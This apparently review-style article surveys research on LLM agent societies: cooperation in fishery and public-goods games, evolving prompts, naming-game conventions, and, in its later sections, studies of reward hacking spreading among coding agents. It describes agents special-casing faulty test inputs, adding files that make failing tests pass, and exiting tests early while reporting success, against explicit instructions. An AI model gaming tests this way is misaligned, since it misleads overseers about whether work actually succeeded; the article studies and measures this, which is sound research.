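Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*, ran 640 simulations of a harder fishery, with 8 or 20 agents and six rounds. The fish multiplied by a random factor between 1 and 3 each round, so a catch that was safe on average could still shrink the stock. Candidates with different personalities, from altruistic to competitive, proposed policies, and the other agents voted. The winner led the discussion but could not force anyone to follow the policy. Survival rates in three of the setups were:

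| Setup | No leader | Fixed leader | Elected leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 8 agents, prompts encourage honesty | 0% | 53% | 63% |
| GPT-4o, 8 agents, prompts allow deception | 0% | 42% | 57% |
| GPT-4.1, 20 agents, prompts encourage honesty | 0% | 47% | 90% |

The figures for fixed leaders are averages across leaders with very different personalities. In the first setup, groups with a fixed leader who valued the whole group's welfare survived 90 per cent of the time, better than the average elected group. Groups with a fixed competitive leader never survived, partly because that leader took about 35 tons per round. Elections help mainly by keeping competitive candidates out of power, because voters rarely chose them. But voting can't do much when there are few good candidates. Only 10 per cent of groups survived when GPT-4o agents could deceive and most of the candidates were self-interested.

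It is less clear how much of the gain over leaderless groups comes from leadership itself. The leaders also fished, and many had instructions to care about the group, which no agent in the leaderless groups had. Adding a few agents with these instructions to a leaderless group might also have helped.

Unelected power can make a shared resource less likely to last. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), four equal agents kept a shared pool near its capacity, while groups with unequal power depleted it sooner and more often.

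### Learning and voting on norms

In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025) made the sustainable catch harder to calculate. Their agents chose how much effort to put into fishing, without being given a formula for the results. They could punish one another, see how well others were doing, and vote each round on a norm written in plain language. Each condition had 10 runs. A run ended when the stock collapsed, an agent starved, or 50 rounds had passed.

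When fish grew back quickly, DeepSeek-R1 often lasted nearly to the 50-round limit, while GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 lasted about 30 rounds. This seems to be because they revised their norms differently. DeepSeek-R1 adjusted its target effort early and later raised it cautiously, whereas GPT-4o hardly changed its target. Some groups of smaller models that started with altruistic norms fished so little that an agent starved.

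Gupta and colleagues also tested groups without social learning, voting, or both. Groups with neither lasted 16.2 rounds on average, and groups that could only learn from others did little better, at 17.6. Groups that could only vote lasted 27.1 rounds, and 38.2 if they began with selfish norms. In a selfish group, the successful agents may be those that overfish, so learning from them can spread overfishing. This danger grows when whole populations evolve by imitation. Voting did not help every model, and GPT-4o groups that could only vote lasted just 16.7 rounds.

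### Laws that the environment enforces

A norm still depends on agents choosing to follow it. Rehm removed this dependence by letting agents write laws as short Python programs, which could limit catches, fine overfishers, redistribute savings or expel members. Software tested each proposal on a copy of the game, the agents voted, and any law that won a majority then ran automatically every round. Each condition had 40 runs, five for each of the eight models.

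With a lake of 100 tons, the share of groups that lasted 12 rounds without starvation rose from 52.5 to 75 per cent. This is promising but uncertain, because the difference was no longer statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons (p = 0.21). The share rose from 0 to 80 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5, which suggests that a binding limit can help a model that overfishes without one. For Mistral Small 4, the share fell from 60 to 20 per cent.

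When the lake's capacity fell to 56 tons, laws hardly helped, and only one group in 40 avoided starvation. A lake that size can supply 28 tons per round, enough for four agents, so expelling one member early would have brought the group's needs within the supply. The agents often proposed expulsions but almost never passed them. Across all lake sizes, they approved 35 per cent of catch limits but only 1.6 per cent of laws whose preview named someone to be expelled. Many of these proposals were also far harsher than necessary. At the smallest lake, 91 of the 118 such bills would have expelled at least two agents at once.

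Approval depended heavily on how the choice was presented. Rehm put slightly different versions of one expulsion law to a vote. Agents approved it 8 per cent of the time when the preview named the victim, and 55 per cent when the expulsion would happen later and the preview named nobody. Most of the agents voting on the delayed version had not overlooked the expulsion, since they mentioned it in their reasons.

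Letting agents reason at greater length and giving them a treasury of 100 tons each raised the success rate at the smallest lake from 2.5 to 27.5 per cent. All 11 groups that succeeded with longer reasoning had expelled members. Rehm's measure counts starvation but not expulsion, so a group could succeed after expelling most of its members. With the treasury, ten of the 11 successful groups kept all five members. The five agents fall short by at most 7 tons per round, or 84 over the whole game, so the treasury could feed everyone if the agents passed a law to share it and did not overfish. Qwen 3.5 Flash kept all five members in every run, while five of the eight models never avoided starvation even with the treasury.

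## Language-model populations that copy their most successful members

A language model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, usually stay fixed while the model is in use. A population of agents running on one model can still evolve, because each agent's behaviour also depends on text, such as a prompt or a written strategy. If agents that score well pass on their text and new agents write variations of it, selection can act on the text alone. People can produce the same effect by copying the model and instructions of a neighbour whose assistant earns more.

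### One generation of the donor game

*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) studies this process with the donor game. Each generation has 12 agents, all running on the same model. Each agent writes a one-sentence strategy and starts with 10 units. In each of 12 rounds, the agents form pairs, each with a donor and a recipient. The donor chooses how many units to give up, and the recipient gets twice that number. Agents alternate between the roles, and the pairing prevents a recipient from repaying its donor directly.

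A donor can therefore gain only if its generosity leads other agents to give to it later. To allow this, each donor sees what share of its units the recipient gave away in the previous round, what the recipient's partner gave in the round before that, and so on, up to three rounds back. This helps a donor tell a miser from an agent that refused to give to one. The simpler rule of giving to anyone who has given has the same weakness as tit-for-tat, because unconditional givers can spread by chance, which then lets free-riders spread.

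If nobody gives anything, every agent ends with 10 units. If everyone always gives everything, the total grows by half in the first round and doubles in each of the next 11, leaving an average of 30,720 units per agent.

The agents play the game twice, so that each is a recipient in the final round of one game. The six with the highest average scores survive. Six new agents then read the survivors' strategies and scores, write their own versions, and join the survivors for the next generation. Each run lasts ten generations.

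Vallinder and Hughes ran the experiment five times with each of three models that are now old. On average, only the Claude 3.5 Sonnet populations became clearly more cooperative. GPT-4o's scores fell in all five runs, and several Gemini 1.5 Flash populations improved before cooperation crashed. In one example, a first-generation Claude agent opened by giving 40 per cent of its units, while a tenth-generation agent opened by giving 62 per cent and had detailed rules for giving less to stingy partners. In a GPT-4o example, the opening gift fell from 20 to 6 per cent over the same period.

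Even Claude succeeded in only three of its five runs. In those runs, first-generation agents gave away 50, 53 and 54 per cent on average, compared with 44 and 47 per cent in the two failures. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that a population needs a minimum level of initial generosity to succeed. This is plausible, but the three successful runs would have had the three highest values by chance one time in ten.

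In another version, donors could punish recipients by spending units to destroy twice as many of theirs. Gemini agents punished in 14 per cent of encounters and ended up poorer. Claude populations ended up richer on average, although their agents punished in only 0.06 per cent of encounters, or roughly four times across all five runs. Either the threat of punishment was enough to make them richer, or the improvement was partly luck.

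It is also unclear how much of Claude's progress came from selection. In its best run, the survivors were more generous than the agents they outlasted in only six of the generations. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, while new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. If a model tends to make advice kinder when rewriting it, a population could become more generous even if its survivors were chosen at random.

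### Change without selection

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) included runs without selection to separate these two causes. Each population had 20 agents, which all ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their prompts. In each of 25 rounds, every agent answered the same arithmetic problem, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936). Agents started with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for each answer, right or wrong.

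One market fined agents 500 units for each wrong answer, and the other charged them 1 unit for every token (a word or part of a word) they wrote. When an agent went bankrupt, the same model rewrote the prompt of one of the five most profitable survivors to replace it. The model's instructions were only to vary the prompt. Neither the agents nor the model rewriting the prompts was told what the market rewarded. The runs without selection had no money. Two random agents left each round, and their replacements' prompts came from random survivors.

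The table shows averages over ten runs per condition:

| Condition | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round |
|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 |
| Charge per token | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 |
| No selection | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 |

Accuracy rose by 57 points with selection (first row) and by 29 points without it, so selection may not account for all of the first rise. The rise without selection was not statistically significant and may have been chance, but the model may also tend to write prompts that encourage careful work.

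Pilgrim and colleagues therefore compared each market's final round with the final round of the runs without selection. Selection explained the higher accuracy in the market with fines, and the lower accuracy and shorter answers in the market that charged per token. It did not clearly explain the longer answers in the market with fines. The comparison may understate the effect of selection in that market, which replaced only 0.74 agents per round. The runs without selection replaced two, which gave any bias in the rewriting more chances to accumulate.

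In a market that charged agents per token, an agent writing 309 tokens per answer lost 209 units a round and went bankrupt in the fifth. Selection therefore favoured short answers, and one of the evolved prompts began "You are a silent calculator". Models do arithmetic better when they write out their working, and the agents lost their accuracy when they stopped doing this, even though the market did not reward wrong answers.

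In eight of the ten runs with a charge per token, all the final agents descended from a single founder. The loss of founding lines is not in itself a sign of selection, because only 6.7 of the 20 lines survived on average in the baseline without selection.

### Why larger groups became selfish

In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) excluded rewriting from the evolutionary process. They first asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini to write strategies for three games. Half the strategies were written with instructions to serve the group ("Collective") and half with instructions to serve themselves ("Selfish"). Each model then translated its strategies into code, which produced 512 strategies for each combination of model, attitude and game.

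Each game lasts 20 rounds, and players see only how many of the others cooperated in the previous round:

- In the public goods game, each player keeps one unit or contributes it. Contributions double and everyone shares the result equally.
- In the collective-risk game, each player again keeps or contributes one unit. Everyone receives 2 units if at least half the group contributes.
- In the common-pool game, each player takes a small or a double portion of a resource. The resource regrows fully if everyone takes the small portion and disappears at once if everyone takes double.

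The simulated population consists of 512 users, each with a model and an attitude. In every generation they play four games in random groups of either 4 or 64. Each user then compares payoffs with one random other user and copies that user's model and attitude with probability

1/(1 + e^(−d)),

where d is how much more the other user earned, on a scale from 0 to 1. The probability is 50 per cent if both earned the same, 52.5 per cent if the other earned 0.1 more, and 73 per cent at most. Any single decision is therefore largely random, but small advantages add up over 2,000 generations. Users who switch draw a new strategy from the stored set, and a small rate of mutation keeps every model and attitude available.

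The table shows averages for the last 100 generations of 100 runs. Welfare is the total payoff, on a scale where 0 per cent is the lowest possible and 100 per cent the highest:

| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
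| Common pool | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

Willis and colleagues think that differences in success between groups partly protected cooperation in the smaller groups. A simplified public goods game shows how this can work. Suppose Collective users contribute in the first round and continue only as long as everyone else does, while Selfish users never contribute. In any mixed group, contributions stop after one round, and each Collective user ends up 1 unit behind each Selfish user. But members of an all-Collective group earn 40 units each over the game, while members of an all-Selfish group earn 20.

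Which attitude spreads depends on how often Collective users end up together. If they make up a share c of a large population and groups have n members, the other members of a Collective user's group are all Collective with probability c^(n−1). The user then earns 1 extra unit in each of the 19 later rounds. The price is a first-round contribution of 1 unit, of which the user gets back 2/n. Collective users therefore do better on average if

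19c^(n−1) > 1 − 2/n.

In groups of 4, Collective users do better once they exceed about 30 per cent of the population, but in groups of 64 they must exceed 95 per cent. When half the population is Collective, the chance that everyone else in a Collective user's group is also Collective is 1 in 8 in groups of 4 and about 1 in 9 quintillion in groups of 64.

The models' actual strategies were more varied. For example, typical Collective strategies from Claude and GPT kept contributing in a group of four as long as at least one other player did. Playing 16 games per generation instead of 4 hardly changed the results, which suggests that cooperation in small groups did not depend on a few users being lucky with their partners. Stronger selection generally reduced the share of Collective users, but larger groups still carried the greater risk of poor outcomes.

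Cooperation was harder to preserve in the collective-risk game because a contribution is wasted unless it makes the difference between missing and reaching the threshold. A contributor gives up 1 unit and can gain 2, so in a single round contributing is worthwhile only if the chance of being decisive is above one half. In a group of four whose other members contribute independently with equal probability, this chance is at most 4 in 9. The Collective strategies also contributed more often than necessary, which let Selfish users hold back without putting the threshold at risk.

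Much of the success of small groups in the common-pool game came from Gemini, which accounted for 84 per cent of users there, split almost evenly between Collective and Selfish strategies. Its Selfish strategies were restrained enough to preserve the resource in groups of four. The damage from overuse is also more visible in a small group. If one player takes a double portion from a full resource, the resource regrows to only 84 per cent of capacity in a group of 4, but to 99 per cent in a group of 64.

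In the public goods game, the return on contributing changed along with group size. The game always doubled contributions, so a contributor got back 50 per cent of its own unit in a group of 4 but only 3 per cent in a group of 64. The evolutionary runs used only these two sizes, so they do not show where between them cooperation fails. Interpolating would be risky, because *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint et al., 2026) found that group size can change collective behaviour in unexpected, nonlinear ways and even overturn the preferences of individual models.

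### Small groups in a larger population

A population can be large even when its groups are small. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, kept groups at six members and varied the number of agents available for selection. In their version of the collective-risk game, each player starts with 40 units and contributes 0, 2 or 4 to a pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool ends below 120, all the players may lose everything they kept.

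Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite almost always contributed 2 units per round, exactly its fair share. Qwen3-235B usually did the same for nine rounds and then contributed nothing in the last. If one Qwen agent and five Gemini agents play this way, the pool ends at 118, 2 units short of the target. With a 90 per cent risk of loss, the Qwen agent can then expect to keep 2.2 units and each Gemini agent 2.0. The Qwen agent is therefore the most successful member of the group, even though it caused the shortfall and six Gemini agents would have kept 20 units each.

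Huynh and colleagues used payoffs from games the models had played against each other to calculate which model would spread by imitation. When the whole population was a single group of six, selection favoured Qwen. At a 90 per cent risk, groups under this selection reached the target 47 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent if a model was picked at random. In a population of 30 that formed random groups of six, selection favoured Gemini at moderate and high risk. The switch from Qwen to Gemini already occurred in populations of seven or eight.

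In a single group, agents can copy only members who shared the same success or failure, so the one who contributed least always looks most successful. In a larger population, members of a failed group can copy members of a successful one. The winner changed when selection was weak or when the researchers removed one of the five models. Huynh and colleagues also cite a 2026 experiment by Luis Celiktemel and others, in which prompts evolved towards defection when individuals competed but stayed cooperative when whole groups competed.

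### When the successful models become common

A model can also score well only because there are weaker models to exploit. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) paired six models with one another in four social dilemmas, including the prisoner's dilemma and a public goods game. They then applied the replicator equation for 1,000 steps, starting from an equal mix of the six.

In the public goods game with contracts, Qwen3-30B earned the second-highest payoff in the equal mix but the second-lowest after selection. On a scale where 0 is the payoff if everyone defects and 1 is the payoff if everyone cooperates, the version of Gemini 3 Flash without step-by-step reasoning scored 1.14 in the equal mix across all four games with contracts, which means it gained at other models' expense. Its score fell to 1.00 as the less successful models disappeared. A ranking from a single tournament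 may therefore not last once people act on it.

CoopEval also compared four institutions. Under repetition, the same two agents keep meeting and remember each other's recent moves. With reputation, agents change partners every round but can see each new partner's record. A mediator follows a published plan to play for the agents that delegate to it, for example cooperating only if everyone has delegated. A contract is an enforceable agreement for agents to pay one another depending on what each does.

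In CoopEval's prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Suppose a contract makes a lone defector pay the cooperator 1.5. An agent then earns more by cooperating, whatever the other player does. It gets 2 instead of 1.5 against a cooperator, and 1.5 instead of 1 against a defector.

The average scores across the four games were:

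| Mechanism | Equal mix of models | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, partner's own record | 0.32 | not calculated |
| Reputation, with records of earlier partners | 0.23 | not calculated |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Without a mechanism to support cooperation, selection removed the little there was. With repetition, mediation and contracts, selection made cooperation almost complete, because models that handled these mechanisms badly earned less and became rarer.

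The result is encouraging but is little evidence of how long cooperation would last. The calculation changes only the shares of the six models, so, as in Axelrod's simulated tournaments, no new strategy can enter. It also starts from one particular mix, and Tewolde and colleagues note that universal defection remains an equilibrium under all four mechanisms. Contracts and mediation assume that something outside the population enforces the agreement.

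Claude agents in the donor game cooperated less when given a shorter record. In CoopEval's reputation results, cooperation was instead slightly lower with the longer record, but the difference is well within the margin of error. The two experiments also used different models and games, so they don't settle how much history agents should see.

### Why cooperation survived in some studies

Other experiments have found that selection favours cooperation without contracts or mediators. In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) had models write complete strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and then simulated evolution among those strategies. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) repeated the experiment with four newer models (GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash), using three prompt styles for each.

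Each population had 12 agents, four with aggressive instructions, four with cooperative ones and four with neutral ones. Pairs played matches of 1,000 rounds, and agents with higher payoffs were more likely to be copied. The simulation ended when one attitude had taken over. Cooperative agents took over most often in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and prompt, and neutral agents did in the other two.

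Cooperative and neutral agents usually cooperated with each other and earned about the same, so comparing their wins is not very informative. With Claude's standard prompt, each won 49 per cent of the runs, as expected from neutral drift. The share of runs won by aggressive agents is more informative, ranging from 2 to 27 per cent, below the 33 per cent expected by chance.

This seems to conflict with the 2026 experiments by Willis and colleagues, which also included GPT-5.4 Mini but in which selfishness prevailed in large groups. Zúñiga Bolívar leaves open whether the selection rule or the population size explains the conflicting results. How the games differ seems a likelier explanation. An agent that stops cooperating in a long two-player match hurts only the player that exploited it, but in an anonymous group of 64 it hurts everyone, including the other cooperators. Models in CoopEval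 also cooperated much more with a lasting partner than with changing ones, which fits this explanation. No experiment has yet changed only this feature of the game while keeping the models and the selection rule the same.

A population's behaviour is hard to predict from the model alone. GPT-4o agents became less generous in the donor game, but aggressive agents won only 14 per cent of the GPT-4o runs with the standard prompt in the 2025 prisoner's dilemma experiment. In *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM Societies*, 50 GPT-4o agents played the repeated prisoner's dilemma while their prompts evolved for 100 generations. Cooperation persisted, but its stability depended heavily on the network that determined who played with whom.

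Mistakes weakened cooperation in all 12 of Zúñiga Bolívar's combinations. When each move had a 10 per cent chance of being reversed, aggressive agents won more often, taking between 14 and 40 per cent of runs. Starting with eight aggressive agents out of 12, without mistakes, was less damaging, as aggressive agents won between 12 and 65 per cent of runs, below the 67 per cent expected by chance. With both mistakes and an aggressive majority, they won between 52 and 77 per cent, so in most combinations selection gave cooperation little or no protection.

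## How conventions and cheating spread through groups of language-model agents

The agents in the previous section copied whoever scored well. Behaviour can also spread without agents comparing scores, because a language model's next choice depends on the text it is given, which often includes what other agents have done. Shared conventions, such as a common name for something, can spread through a group this way, and so can cheating.

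### Agreeing on a name without a leader

*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) studies conventions with the naming game. In each interaction, two randomly chosen agents each pick a name from the same list of ten letters, without seeing the other's choice. If the names match, both gain 100 points, and if not, both lose 50. Each agent remembers only its own last five interactions. The instructions describe a two-player game and never mention a larger group, so no agent has a reason to seek agreement across the whole population.

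The experiments used groups of 24 agents. Every agent in a group ran on the same model, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or one of three generations of Llama. At first, several letters were about equally popular, and paired agents rarely chose the same one. Then one letter became more popular than the others and the whole group adopted it, within about 15 rounds for every model except Llama 2, the oldest. Groups of 200 Llama 3 agents also agreed on a letter, as did groups that chose from the whole alphabet.

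A convention can form without a leader because agents repeat letters that match. A letter that becomes slightly more common is more likely to match, so agents repeat it more often and it becomes more common still.

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, objected that the models may simply have read about such games in their training data. They showed the rules to 14 models, and most recognised a coordination game and knew that repeating a successful choice is the best move. In their *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery and colleagues pointed out that the models they questioned all assumed a single opponent. If each pair stuck to the first letter that worked, different pairs would keep different letters and the group would never agree. Knowing the game also doesn't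 let an agent predict which letter will win.

However, agents can agree partly because they favour the same positions in a list. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026), all agents first saw the names in the same order. When each agent instead saw its own random order, seven of eight models still reached agreement but took 1.5 to 2.5 times as long, and the eighth no longer agreed reliably. Flint Ashery and colleagues shuffled the list for every agent at every interaction, so list order cannot explain their results.

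### How a group comes to prefer a name that its members do not

If all letters are equally good, each should win equally often. Flint Ashery and colleagues tested this with two letters, Q and M. Llama 3.1 agents with no memory chose M 50.8 per cent of the time, indistinguishable from an even split, yet M won all 40 runs. M also won all 40 runs with Llama 3 and 36 with Llama 2. It won 26 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which could be chance (p = 0.08 in a two-sided test).

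The preference comes from how Llama 3.1 agents respond to their first few interactions. After one interaction, an agent almost always picks whatever its partner just picked. It keeps its letter after a match 99 per cent of the time and switches after a mismatch 97 per cent of the time. When two mismatched agents both switch, they swap letters, so the number of agents using M stays the same.

The letters stop being equivalent after a second mismatch. When two agents have each mismatched twice and switched letters in between, the one that has just played M repeats it 55 per cent of the time, while the one that has just played Q repeats it only 15 per cent of the time. Agents in this position therefore switch from Q to M nearly twice as often as from M to Q. The chance that both choose M next is 0.55 × 0.85, or 47 per cent, and the chance that both choose Q is 0.45 × 0.15, or 7 per cent. Testing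 an agent's first choice cannot reveal this preference, because it appears only once the agent has a history.

Interaction can also strengthen or reverse a preference that agents already have. Flint et al. found both effects when they tested four models on eleven pairs of words. Individual Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to agree on "gay". Results were also more predictable in larger groups. When GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African", they settled on "African" in 63 per cent of runs in the smallest groups shown and in every run in the largest. The group size at which the result became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

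### How many committed agents can overturn a convention

Once a group has agreed, an agent that uses a different letter loses points, so no agent gains by switching alone. To see how large a disturbance a convention can withstand, Flint Ashery and colleagues started groups in complete agreement and introduced committed agents, which always used the other letter. The table shows how many it took to convert the whole group:

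| Model | Group size | Committed agents needed to replace M | Committed agents needed to replace Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48 | 6 (12.5%) | 1 (2%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Llama 2 70B | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

Llama 3.1 groups abandoned Q without any committed agents. In Llama 2 groups, committed agents had to be a majority to replace M. These thresholds are rough because each is based on ten runs, or three for Llama 3, whose agents also had a shorter memory. For the other three models, the change had to happen within 30 rounds, so a smaller committed group might have succeeded given more time.

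A simple model shows why a minority can be enough to overturn a convention. Suppose each ordinary agent uses the new letter only if at least three of its last five partners did. In a large group with 10 per cent committed agents, few ordinary agents meet three of them in five interactions, and use of the new letter settles at about 11 per cent. With 16 per cent committed, it settles at about 23 per cent. With 17 per cent, there are enough converts to create further converts, until every agent uses the new letter.

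The threshold also depends on who meets whom. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, simulated 10,000 agents using response probabilities taken from four language models. On the network with the most unequal numbers of connections, the median threshold was 16 per cent when they placed committed agents at random, 3 per cent when they placed them in the most connected positions, and 35 per cent when they placed them in the least connected. For comparison, they cite thresholds of 25 per cent in experiments with people and 10 to 40 per cent in theoretical models. For most of the language models, conventions were also easier to overturn on the networks than in groups where anyone could meet anyone, so experiments with random pairing may overstate how robust a convention is.

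### A test that honest code fails

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on reward hacking, which means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in how the work is graded. Unlike the choice of letter in the naming game, it matters whether agents adopt this behaviour. The experiments used about 20,000 agents, most of them running on GPT-5.6 Luna.

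Each agent received a programming problem and a file of tests. One test expected a wrong answer, so every correct solution failed it. The instructions told agents not to change the tests or write code that treated the test inputs as special cases, and to stop and explain why if the task was impossible as specified. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test, or report the fault. A cheating agent typically wrote code that recognised the faulty test's input and returned the answer the test expected.

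When agents worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16 for three rounds, with a shared record of the code each teammate had submitted in the previous round. An automatic check labelled code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it didn't. In the first round, 33 per cent of agents cheated, even though the record did not yet contain any code to copy.

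The rise came from one sentence in the team instructions, which told agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Cheating was still banned, but the sentence told agents that it would work. When Vaid gave the sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated. Team agents with an empty record and without the sentence cheated in only 4 of 68 cases.

Once the record contained an accepted cheat, 94 per cent of the agents who saw it cheated too, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work. This comparison probably exaggerates the effect of exposure. Some problems may tempt agents more than others, and a team working on a tempting problem is more likely both to have a cheat in its record and to produce new ones. Later experiments avoided this by planting cheats in the record:

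| Model | No accepted cheat in the record | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

A single accepted cheat led most agents to cheat, whichever of these models they ran on. By comparison, most of the naming-game groups needed several committed agents to change what the others did.

### Labels, reviewers and warnings

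Fewer agents copied a cheat when the record showed it as rejected instead of accepted, but most still did. Copying fell from 96 to 68 per cent when the record included a note that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance.

Vaid also replaced the automatic check with an AI reviewer that read the code. The reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but rejecting a cheat did not stop it from influencing other agents. Of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record, almost always labelled as rejected, 59 cheated themselves.

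Warnings from honest agents worked better, unless the record already labelled the cheat as accepted. In one experiment with an unlabelled cheat, 61 of 80 agents cheated when nobody warned them, 12 after one warning in the team chat and 2 after two. In another, 20 per cent of agents cheated after a warning when the cheat was unlabelled, compared with 82 per cent after the same warning when it was labelled as accepted. A message from the cheater recommending the method made no difference.

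The warning's placement and timing may also matter. When an honest agent's note about the faulty test appeared in the record above that agent's code, 78 of 84 agents still copied an accepted cheat, compared with 81 without the note. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) examined ideas that agents pass on to one another. In that study, a brief warning in an agent's instructions before any contact gave near-total immunity, and harmful ideas spread less well than benign ones.

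Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, tested reviewers in a different setting, where one agent planned the work and another wrote the code. Asking the coding agent to check its own work reduced cheating with every model, but most models still cheated sometimes. Separate reviewing agents blocked most cheats, but even the strictest rejected some honest solutions. Most reviewers let more cheats through when they could see that the code had passed the flawed tests. An acceptance label can therefore mislead reviewers as well as the agents that copy the code.

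### Networks and new problems

Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents to follow a cheat through a larger group. Each agent worked on one problem for five rounds and saw the unlabelled code its six neighbours had submitted in the previous round. One planted agent cheated in every round, and another 64 planted agents submitted honest code.

On the first problem, 11 per cent of the other agents cheated in the first round after the planted cheat, and 30 per cent did so three rounds later. When the planted honest agents posted warnings, 12 per cent cheated in that later round. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent for agents with none. Cheating reached 34 per cent of agents in networks with random links and 26 per cent in networks where an agent's neighbours were also neighbours of one another, but there were too few networks to tell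 whether this difference was real.

On the second problem, no agent cheated in any of 3,055 cases. Each agent worked on only one problem, so none of these agents had cheated on the first. The spread of cheating therefore depends heavily on the task, and the rise to 30 per cent occurred on only one problem. Cheating might fail to spread on a problem where the cheat is harder to write or the fault in the test is more obvious.

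Another experiment tested whether cheating carries over to new work. Agents solved two problems in the same conversation, with an empty record for the second. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat during the first problem, 70 per cent cheated on the second, compared with 32 per cent of those whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over the second problem with only the first agent's notes, it cheated 39 per cent of the time if the first agent had seen an accepted cheat and 32 per cent if the first agent's record had been empty. Most of the carry-over therefore seems to depend on the full conversation. Starting new tasks in new conversations could limit it, though a shared memory that stores old code might bring it back.

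### Which models copy cheats

Claude Opus 5.5, the only Anthropic model Vaid tested, never copied the cheat. When the record contained an accepted cheat, the model reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Accepted cheats increased cheating in all five OpenAI models.

Hu and colleagues found the opposite ordering. They trained small open models until they cheated, then showed the small models' code from other tasks to 14 models without this training. After seeing ten examples of code that passed the tests, Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 85 per cent of cases and GPT-5.5 in 0.4 per cent. The newer Claude Opus 5 cheated in 17 per cent, so models from the same company can differ as much as models from different companies.

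The rate of cheating also depended on the kind of cheat in the examples. The 85 per cent figure is for an extra file that made failing tests appear to pass. When the examples instead ended the test program early and reported success, Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in only 19 per cent of cases. Hu and colleagues suggest that the extra file looked like an ordinary part of the test setup, while a command to quit looked out of place.

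A model may have a low cheating rate because it can't recognise a cheat or make it work, rather than because it has good intentions. This is unlikely for Claude Opus 5.5, which identified the fault every time. GPT-5.5's low rate also depended on the situation. After its first attempt failed and it received the error report, it cheated in 25 per cent of cases with the same ten examples. A ranking of models from one experiment is therefore a poor guide to their behaviour in another.

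### Permission or method?

After a cheat is accepted, other agents may treat the acceptance as permission to break the rule, or they may learn from the code how to pass a test that had seemed impossible.

The best evidence that agents cheat more when cheating seems permitted is that the acceptance sentence increased cheating even when there was no cheat to learn from. Changing only the label on the same code also changed how many agents copied it. Agents often mentioned the acceptance in their written reasoning, although such reasoning can leave out the real causes of a model's behaviour.

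In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026), twelve models acted as a company's purchasing assistant and could save money by ignoring an environmental regulation. With weak enforcement, only 8 per cent of Grok 4.1 Fast's choices complied, but this rose to 92 per cent when the model learned that another company had been fined. News that another company had escaped an audit lowered compliance significantly in two models, by 41 and 28 percentage points. Any of the models could pick a cheaper supplier, so the news cannot have worked by teaching them how to break the rule. But it may have changed their estimate of the risk rather than their view of what was allowed.

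Agents copied cheats without any sign of approval, which is evidence that the cheats spread by showing agents a method. In one of Vaid's experiments, 54 of 84 agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat, even though the record had neither labels nor the acceptance sentence. Agents also copied cheats that the AI reviewer had rejected. In an early experiment, showing single agents a working cheat without naming its source raised the number who cheated from 4 in 60 to 12 in 60. Presenting the cheat as a teammate's accepted work made no further difference.

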